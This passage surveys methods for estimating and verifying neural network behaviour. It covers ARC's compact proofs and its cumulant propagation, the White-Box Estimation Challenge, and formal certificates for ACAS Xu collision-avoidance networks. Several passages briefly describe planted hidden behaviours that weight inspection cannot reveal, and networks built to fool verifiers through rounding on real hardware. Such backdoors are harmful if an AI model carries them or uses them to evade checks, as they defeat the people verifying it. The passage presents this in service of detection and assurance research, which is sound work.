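The idea of testing an explanation by the number it yields comes from earlier work that ARC funded. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of networks to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. They trained small transformers from 151 random seeds to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

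The networks all work in much the same way. A single attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 20 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as a 10.

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists, so it is possible to run a network on every one and prove its exact accuracy. An explanation allows shorter proofs. For example, the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number. If the network is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers in each, it must therefore also be right on the lists that mix them. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, which rely on the explanation to different degrees. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

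| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst combination | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace some matrices by simpler approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times less computing than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. Proofs of the last kind make more use of the explanation and save more computing as networks get larger, but they guarantee much less. Proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees when the simplified matrices were closer to the real ones. So a proof can show how well an explanation fits, as well as how much computing it saves.

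The main obstacle was the small, patternless part of the weights that no explanation covers. A proof has to allow for the errors from this part combining in the worst possible way. Suppose there are 10,000 errors, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the sum will typically be around 1, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices that the network multiplies together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They expect the problem to get worse with more layers.

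ARC concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because it is very hard to prove that something has no pattern. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although everyone expects it. ARC therefore wants to make estimates by assuming there is no pattern, and to revise them if someone points one out. The estimate that Antihydra has a 1 in 500 chance of ever stopping comes from the same kind of reasoning. This approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did for the network that finds the largest of four numbers.

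However, such an estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate, and it can be badly wrong if the errors have a pattern that nobody has noticed. A hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose would be such a pattern. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching thoroughly for patterns and by building the explanation during training, as the behaviour forms.

### Later proofs

Proofs have been especially useful for exposing explanations that only seemed complete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two shuffles of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had given different explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues turned one of these explanations into a proof, but it guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%. A proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least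 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. It ran in 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair of shuffles.

For about half of the networks, the guarantee was again 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks lacked a regularity that the explanation assumed, so the failed proofs had revealed a real gap in it. But they warn that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever wrote the proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The earlier explanation, for example, had identified real properties of the neurons even though its proof guaranteed nothing.

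In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained a layer that earlier researchers had described only by running it on every input. Their networks add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Each neuron in the layer in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles together approximate an integral. This let them bound the layer's error without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers, using computation proportional to the number of weights in the layer.

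People wrote all these proofs by hand for particular tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate such proofs from a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the activations in several layers of the first as mixtures of a limited number of features. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model.

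In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved a narrower result for GPT-2, which limits how far simpler stand-ins for its layers can depart from the real layers when words are swapped for synonyms. Researchers often study such stand-ins in place of a language model's actual layers. The limits were much looser in later layers. Taking the proof into account when training one stand-in tightened its limit by about 90%, but even then only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after such swaps. Each proof covers a single layer because the verification software can't yet handle the full model.

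### Is full understanding the right goal?

Many researchers prefer partial explanations of large models to complete explanations of tiny networks. Also, no one needs a mechanistic estimate just to learn that a network is right 95.3% of the time. Ten thousand sample runs take a moment on an ordinary computer and give that figure to within about 0.2 percentage points.

ARC replies that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand a network that does only this. The argument is convincing for researchers who want complete understanding, but it doesn't apply to those who never hoped for it.

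ARC's better argument is that a method that works from the weights might estimate the rate of failures too rare for sampling to measure, such as one that happens once in a trillion inputs. Even for the 10-parameter network, sampling needs over a million runs to give a decent estimate of the error rate. Such a method doesn't require full understanding in the sense of surprise accounting, and ARC says it now concentrates on matching sampling, which it generally considers easier than full understanding.

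Such a method might not help anyone understand the network, either. ARC wants an algorithm that takes in weights and produces estimates, and admits that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use a broader standard, judging explanations by virtues drawn from the philosophy of science, including simplicity, success on new cases, and accounting for several facts at once. Compact proofs do well on many of these, but the two note that nobody knows how to scale the proofs to much larger models. By this broader standard, the five decoded neurons already have some value, since they led ARC to a hand-built network that is right more often than the trained one.

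## Estimating a random network's average behaviour from its weights

Before training, a network's weights are usually random. ARC began its search for a general method with these untrained networks because they are the simplest and because every trained network starts as one. Hardly anyone needs to know a random network's average output, but estimating it is a good test of whether reading the weights can be more efficient than running the network.

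For a single neuron, it is much more efficient. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(x), and its input x follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average output is

$$\int_0^\infty x\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

The formula gives the average to any number of digits. The variance of the output is ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, so the average of N sample runs has a typical error of √(0.341/N). Reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 340,000 runs.

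If the neuron's input has mean μ and standard deviation σ instead, the average output is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. This is enough to work out the distance network's average output when its two inputs are independent and standard normal. The difference x₁ − x₂ then has mean 0 and variance 2, so each neuron averages √2 × 0.399 ≈ 0.564, and the average distance is about 1.128.

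### Three one-in-a-million events

Knowing a system's structure can also help estimate the probability of events too rare to see in testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that raises an alarm only if three conditions hold at once. The conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million, so the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one alarm by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the structure can instead estimate the three probabilities separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply them.

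The estimate depends on the conditions being independent, which has to be established from the structure. If the third condition always held whenever the first two did, the alarm would be a million times more likely, at 10⁻¹², but a few million test runs would almost certainly look the same in either case.

ARC has a practical use in mind. A developer could build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for the kinds of input that make them most likely, and train the model to make them less likely. If the catastrophes are too rare to turn up in samples, this training has nothing to work with. (The detector could also make mistakes, which is a separate problem.)

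### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is more modest than the example. It is that for any type of network, some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about the weights, can estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computing.

To put this in symbols, let M be a network with weights θ, and split its input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The estimator G receives the weights, the advice π, the context, and about as much time as N runs of the network would take. For all weights θ there should be some advice π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every N

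$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,N) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over random contexts or random remainders, and Var is the variance. The right side is the average squared error of N sample runs.

The context is there so that the advice can't simply contain the answer, as it could if there were only one average to estimate. If the context is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, far too many to list, so the advice has to contain information about the network that helps with most of them.

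The statement isn't fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". A mechanistic method may run the network, but it may not assume that the inputs it tries are representative. Suppose the known structure suggests an average of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. A sampler would estimate the average at 1, but ARC wants a mechanistic method to answer 100/2ⁿ, because the method can't assume that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones. This answer is terrible if the network outputs 1 on every input. ARC believes that a short explanation for the constant output would then exist, and that good advice would include it.

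ARC wants an algorithm that can use the advice. The advice isn't meant for people to read, and ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. If this works, people will be able to predict a network's average behaviour without understanding the network, much as they can rely on the Riemann proof without knowing why the theorem is true.

Matching sampling would be of little use for rare events. An event with a small probability p has a variance of about p, so the principle allows a typical error of √(p/N), where N is the number of runs. For p = 10⁻¹⁸ and a million runs, that is 10⁻¹², a million times the probability itself, so an estimator that always returned zero would pass. ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks contain so much patternless detail that no method could do much better. It hopes that a mechanistic method that is never worse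 than sampling will be far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but this doesn't follow from the principle.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main method for random networks, cumulant propagation, passes a description of all the inputs through the network one layer at a time, instead of running the network on individual inputs.

The description consists of cumulants, numbers that summarise the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, which show how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, for single neurons and for groups of two or three. Cumulants from the third order upwards are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal.

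The method has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input. For independent standard normal inputs, every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by a layer's weights. This step is exact. For example, the mean of 2a − b is twice the mean of a minus the mean of b.
3. Apply ReLU, using a series of corrections to what would happen if the neurons' inputs were normal. This step is approximate, because the method leaves out all cumulants above a chosen order.
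4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last layer, and report the means.

Suppose we feed the distance network's output y into one more neuron, which computes ReLU(−y). A distance is never negative, so this neuron always outputs 0. But if we approximate y with a normal distribution that has the same mean, 1.128, and standard deviation, 0.853, about 9% of the distances fall below zero, and the formula for one neuron gives an average output of 0.037. The true distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of large distances. Correcting for this with the third cumulant brings the estimate down to 0.006.

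Errors of this kind are usually smaller in wide random networks, which have many neurons in each layer, because each neuron adds up hundreds of activations and a sum of many nearly independent numbers is approximately normally distributed. But a wide network has a huge number of cumulants. A layer of 256 neurons has 256³, or almost 17 million, third-order cumulants, counting every ordering, and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones.

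### Beating sampling with four layers

ARC first described cumulant propagation in 2022. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version that clearly beats sampling on some networks. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network like those above.) One improvement is to store the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form, which reduces computation by a factor of about the network's width. Another is to treat more carefully the cumulants in which the same neuron appears twice, because these don't shrink as the network gets wider.

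The task is to estimate a particular random network's average output over its inputs, given its weights. Averaged over all possible random weights, the output is zero, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive. General facts about random networks are therefore not enough, and the method has to use this network's actual weights.

Wu and colleagues did better than sampling on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They also proved that the advantage grows in proportion to the width for networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU, provided the number of layers is fixed and the target accuracy is high enough.

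The method often takes longer to run than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because nobody has made a serious effort to adapt it to the hardware. That matters little for the scientific question of how much can be learned from the weights with a given amount of arithmetic.

The results for rare events are more important for ARC's purpose. An event that happens once in 100 million runs probably won't appear in a million runs, so sampling can show only that it is rare. With about the same amount of arithmetic as N sample runs, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities as low as 1/(100N) to within 30%. This is the best evidence so far that mechanistic methods can find what sampling misses, but it covers only random networks, where the rare event is just an unusually large output.

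Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one network to imitate another of a different width. Ordinary training worked at least as well, so the experiment shows only that training on estimates is possible. The method is attractive because it could in principle make a disaster less likely before it has ever happened, whereas ordinary training takes no account of a disaster that never appears in the training examples.

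### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The method gets worse as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\text{number of layers}}{\text{width}}\right)^K,$$

where K is the highest order of cumulant it tracks. With four layers of 256 neurons the ratio is 1/64, but with 32 layers it is 1/8, which makes this limit 512 times higher for K = 3.

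In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts AI competitions, opened a contest to find better methods. Contestants could use sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it. AIcrowd scored each entry by multiplying its squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, so lower scores were better. Using less than a minimum share did not lower the score further.

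In Phase 1, which ran until the end of July, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs. Henry (2026), in *A technique census of Phase 1*, surveyed contestants' published methods. One contestant, Kwon, tested ARC's own third-order method at different depths. Its gain fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable, though Henry doesn't say which baseline these figures use. The fourth-order method ran out of memory.

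Kwon traced part of the problem to the size of the random weights. ARC uses the standard size, which puts the network at the edge of chaos, where signals neither die out nor blow up from layer to layer. For the same reason, errors in the estimated means don't fade, so they accumulate over the 32 layers.

The best documented entries all ran the network. Henry describes how Team SOX used a quick calculation with means and variances to sort the neurons into three groups: almost always off, almost always on, and uncertain. The team then used its samples mainly on the uncertain neurons.

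Other entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set. These networks have no biases, so doubling an input doubles the output. A formula can therefore average over the inputs' lengths, leaving only their directions to test. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used the same 66,048 directions for every network. They are spread so evenly that they give the exact average of any polynomial up to the fifth degree. Another contestant, konstantin_baltsat, independently arrived at the same set. This method still estimates the network's average behaviour by running it.

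*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a mechanistic entry based on cumulant propagation and reports that it did not do well.

| Phase 1 method | Score, in units of 10⁻⁷ (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Fixed inputs (konstantin_baltsat) | 1.44 |
| Fixed inputs (skye_nygaard) | 1.55 |
| Sorted neurons and sampling (Team SOX) | 1.55 |
| Plain sampling | 6.47 |
| Cumulant propagation (Team Puffi) | 16.5 |

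Mechanistic estimates were still useful as an aid to sampling. Kwon used one to predict the average activations at the sixth layer. If a sample's activations are higher than predicted, the sample is probably unrepresentative in a way that also affects the final outputs, and one can correct for this. The correction reduced the squared error by a factor of 2.39.

The leading entries had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than any of these. Their methods were still secret in August, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) notes that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The results went against ARC's expectation for networks this deep and narrow, although someone may yet find a better mechanistic method.

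### A second round with wider networks

For Phase 2, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This returned the ratio of layers to width to 1/64, as in the successful experiments of Wu and colleagues. The budget again covered about 65,000 runs.

*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a one-person entry, with code written by Claude, that ranked about tenth in September. It used third-order cumulants and a simplified version of the fourth-order ones, and scored about 200 times better than sampling. ARC's published third-order method would have needed 3.7 times the budget, and much of the work therefore went into reducing the amount of computation. The entry eventually used a quarter of the budget.

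One of the shortcuts replaced most of the fourth-order calculation with a single number per layer, which halved the error. 504aldo fitted these numbers to eight example networks and doesn't know why the shortcut works. The estimator therefore relies partly on those examples as well as on the weights it is given. The numbers can be expected to fit the other networks in the contest, because all the networks come from the same random distribution.

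About nine entries did better, with lower errors or less computing. 504aldo didn't know how the leaders did it. The leaders probably analysed the weights in some way, since sampling alone was far behind at this size. These rankings are from the public leaderboard, though, and the prizes depend on a re-run with networks that no contestant has seen.

Together, the two rounds support a limited version of ARC's claim. If a random network is much wider than it is deep, someone with complete access to it can estimate its average output far more efficiently than by running it. For deeper, narrower networks, the best known approach is to run the network on well-chosen inputs. ARC says people should ultimately use whichever method works best.

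### From random networks to trained ones

A more serious objection is that the networks people deploy are trained. Cumulant propagation works because the activations in a wide random network are close to normally distributed, so a few low-order corrections are enough. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are too many high-order cumulants to track them all.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the starting case, and the next step is to show that if we can estimate a network's behaviour well, we still can after training changes its weights slightly. At every training step, an algorithm would update the advice, which lists the high-order cumulants that matter. ARC calls this next step much harder than the starting case. In 2025 it reported some progress on trained two-layer networks, but the difficulty grows quickly, as the 432-parameter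 network that finds the second-largest number shows.

The advice might also exist without anyone being able to find it. Obfuscation makes this a concern, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that someone can plant behaviour in a network that no efficient inspection of the weights reveals. ARC therefore proposes a second version of the principle, called "train and explain", in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside the training, has access to every random choice made in it, and builds up the advice as the weights take shape. ARC conjectures that this need not take much more computing than the training itself. If it took the same amount, producing a model would take twice as much computing, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding a catastrophe.

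This is a reasonable answer for a developer who trains a model and wants to know what it will do. It is much less useful to an outside evaluator who receives only the finished weights, because the guarantee depends on having watched the training. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the evaluator might need "outside-the-box" records as well as white-box access.

ARC has also considered advice that would describe a structured random process likely to produce weights like the network's own, so that the methods for random networks apply again. ARC doubts that this works as stated. For example, a network might begin by scrambling some of its weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and a good description of the original weights might then give no useful information about the scrambled ones.

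Another limitation is that all these estimates need an exact description of the inputs. We can give one for inputs drawn from a normal distribution, positions in a board game, or a simulated physical environment, but not for the messages people will send to a chatbot.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's argument that useful advice should exist starts from coincidences. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of its inputs, although a simple estimate gives 50%. With so many inputs, a gap of this size is far too large to be chance if they all behave independently, so something about the circuit must be responsible. Perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, but advice that identifies the ten bits is enough, because the estimator can then try all 1,024 combinations. Sampling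 would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that an apparently outrageous coincidence always has a reason. In 2025 ARC turned this idea into a precise statement about reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. If the strings are 300 bits long, 2²⁰⁰ inputs end in 100 zeros. In a random circuit, each of these has a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ of giving an output that also ends in 100 zeros, so around 2¹⁰⁰ of them should do so. If none did, it would be an outrageous coincidence, unless the circuit's structure prevented it.

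The no-coincidence conjecture states that a fast program can check advice about such circuits and meet two conditions. For every circuit in which no input succeeds, some advice of manageable length passes the check, and for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice passes. This is a weaker requirement than a proof that no input succeeds, because the program may accept advice for up to 1% of random circuits even if some input does succeed. The advice only has to show that the circuit is unusual in a relevant way.

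The conjecture remains unproved. If it is false, some circuits have an extraordinary property without a short explanation, and a trained network might have such a property too. Even if it is true, ARC would still have to show that someone can find the advice and use it to estimate averages, because the conjecture is only that advice exists, and only for one extreme property.

ARC's other evidence comes from problems it has solved. It has a mechanistic method that competes with sampling at estimating how much of a space satisfies a random set of linear inequalities, and it has extended this method to random logical formulas and random matrices. But these problems are all random, so there is little hidden structure for the advice to contain. Trained networks are a harder test of the principle because training has given them such structure.

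## Formal certificates for aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Even an accurate estimate of a network's average behaviour doesn't rule out a rare disaster. Engineers need a proof for that. Among trained networks, researchers have most often attempted such proofs on those of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system was designed around a table that turns sensor measurements into advice. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

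Each network has about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLU neurons. Its five inputs describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, in radians from straight ahead
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

Each network outputs scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (no need to turn), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second and a weak turn is 1.5. The system chooses which of its 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft lose their vertical separation.

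Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all of them had gone well, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 500,000 encounters by the 3/N rule.

### Two properties as inequalities

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have. According to one of them, if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the advice is never "clear of conflict". In symbols, with s for a score, whenever

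$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

the network must give

$$s_{\text{clear}} > \min(s_{\text{weak left}},\, s_{\text{weak right}},\, s_{\text{strong left}},\, s_{\text{strong right}}).$$

Another property concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. "Clear of conflict" should then get a reasonably low score:

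$$\rho \ge 55{,}947.691,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145,\quad v_{\text{int}} \le 60 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s_{\text{clear}} \le 1500.$$

A verifier is a program that takes a network and such a property and looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions but gives a forbidden output. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

### Bounds and cases

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how verifiers work:

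$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

Suppose we want the largest possible output. Interval arithmetic, which Tucker used for the Lorenz attractor, gives a quick upper bound. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high, because interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. One neuron receives x and the other −x, so they can't both output 1 on the same input.

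We can get the exact bound by splitting the problem at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the true bound is 1.

Splitting works for any ReLU network. Once we know which neurons are on and which are off, the network is just a set of linear equations, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input in that case violates the property. But 300 neurons can be on or off in up to

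$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

combinations, so nobody can go through them one at a time.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But a method that could quickly find a counterexample in any network that has one would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

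The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let the inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above becomes

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - (a + b + (1 - c))\big).$$

If at least one of the three conditions holds, the sum in the inner brackets is 1 or more, so the ReLU gives 0 and y is 1. If none holds, y is 0. The network computes one y for each of the n clauses and adds them up. Its output can reach n if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who can verify the property "the output never reaches n" can solve the puzzle.

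This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. If they could all be ½, every clause would add up to 1.5 and pass. The extra condition that Katz and colleagues printed to prevent this doesn't exclude ½, but the proof is easy to repair. For every input, we can add a copy of the distance network that measures how far the input is from ½, and require

$$\text{ReLU}(a - \tfrac12) + \text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - a) = \tfrac12.$$

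Between 0 and 1, only the two end points satisfy this.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so like Rice's theorem, it doesn't determine how hard any particular network is to verify. It is a milder barrier than Rice's theorem because trying all the cases would always give an answer eventually.

### How verifiers skip most of the cases

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, let neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searched for a counterexample, then repaired them. It split a neuron into its two cases, on and off, only after five repairs had failed. Often, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off. Proving the property about the head-on intruder for 42 networks took 52,080 splits, or about 1,240 per network.

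Today's best verifiers rely on better bounds. Instead of storing just a lowest and highest value for each neuron, they store straight lines that the neuron's output can't cross. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of its graph. For the example network, this gives

$$y \le \frac{x + 1}{2} + \frac{-x + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The x's cancel, which gives the true bound without splitting. Passing such lines through the network layer by layer is called linear bound propagation.

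For the lower bound, we can choose any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, because all such lines stay below ReLU(z). If we use slope 1 for both neurons, we get y ≥ x − x = 0, which is exact. If we use slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, we get only y ≥ x, and x can be as low as −1. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts these slopes with gradients, much as training adjusts weights.

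The lines are still loose in places. At z = 0 the upper line gives ½, although ReLU(0) is 0, and this slack builds up over many layers. When the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the verifier uses a method called branch and bound. It splits a neuron or a range of inputs in two and computes new bounds for each half. It then discards any half where the new bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes" because they overestimate so much, but says that they work well in practice.

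### The 2026 competition

In 2017 Reluplex took about four and a half days to prove the property about the distant intruder for 41 of the 45 networks, and timed out on the other four. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three tools have now settled all 186 standard combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47.

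The competition takes place every year. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven in 2026. α,β-CROWN won in 2026. A close second was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. These are some of the winner's results:

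| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

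The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is more than 10,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, but each of its 18 properties concerns a single photograph. The verifier has to prove that the label stays the same if certain pixels change slightly, in some problems just one pixel and in others all of them. Bounds can stay tight over such a small range of inputs, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of possible encounters.

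Training can also make a network easier to certify, at some loss of accuracy. One classifier trained for this purpose labels 83.5% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the two figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Even 8 steps is a small change, far smaller than the change rain makes to a picture.

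### Transformers

Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies inputs by fixed weights. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Their product is never above A = q − k + 1 or B = k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, A is 3 and B is −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the values of A and B swap. The smaller of the two is always the tighter bound, but it isn't a flat plane, so passing it through the network takes too much computation. Liu and colleagues noticed that the smaller of the two equals A − ReLU(A − B), so existing methods for ReLU also work here. The new bounds were more precise than the earlier ones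 on most of 1,400 test problems. The tests used ten small classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and the problems involved small changes to the numbers that represent the text's words.

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their pictures correctly. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. This may be a real advance, but a wrongly reported proof would probably not have been caught, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had left out the pictures for which it could find counterexamples. On other problems, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

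Researchers have certified much less about language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes how to replace one mechanism in a GPT-2-sized model with a short symbolic program and prove several facts about it over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The proof doesn't cover the original GPT-2. *BlockCert* (2025), which certifies simplified copies of a transformer's layers, also states that it gives no formal guarantee over all inputs to a real language model.

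### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate for ACAS Xu covers only the inputs and the property that someone wrote down, and a property that seems obvious can be wrong. Katz and colleagues also tested whether "clear of conflict" is never the *worst*-rated advice when the intruder is distant and slow. Of the 36 networks they tested, 35 violated this property. They then learned that the behaviour was acceptable and the property was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn, they may go on doing so even when the intruder is far away. Another counterexample revealed a real fault, an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

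The proof also doesn't cover the sensors or the aircraft. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may give advice that suits the reported distance but not the real one. Even correct advice may come too late. In the head-on property, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet. The certificate guarantees that the network will advise a turn, which may not prevent a collision.

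Most proofs also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the network on board the aircraft rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this difference to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but can behave entirely differently on hardware with a particular precision or order of additions. All the verifiers they tested failed to detect this behaviour. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

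This is a serious problem if the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding should matter mainly when an output is very close to the limit, so a proof with some margin gives reasonable protection.

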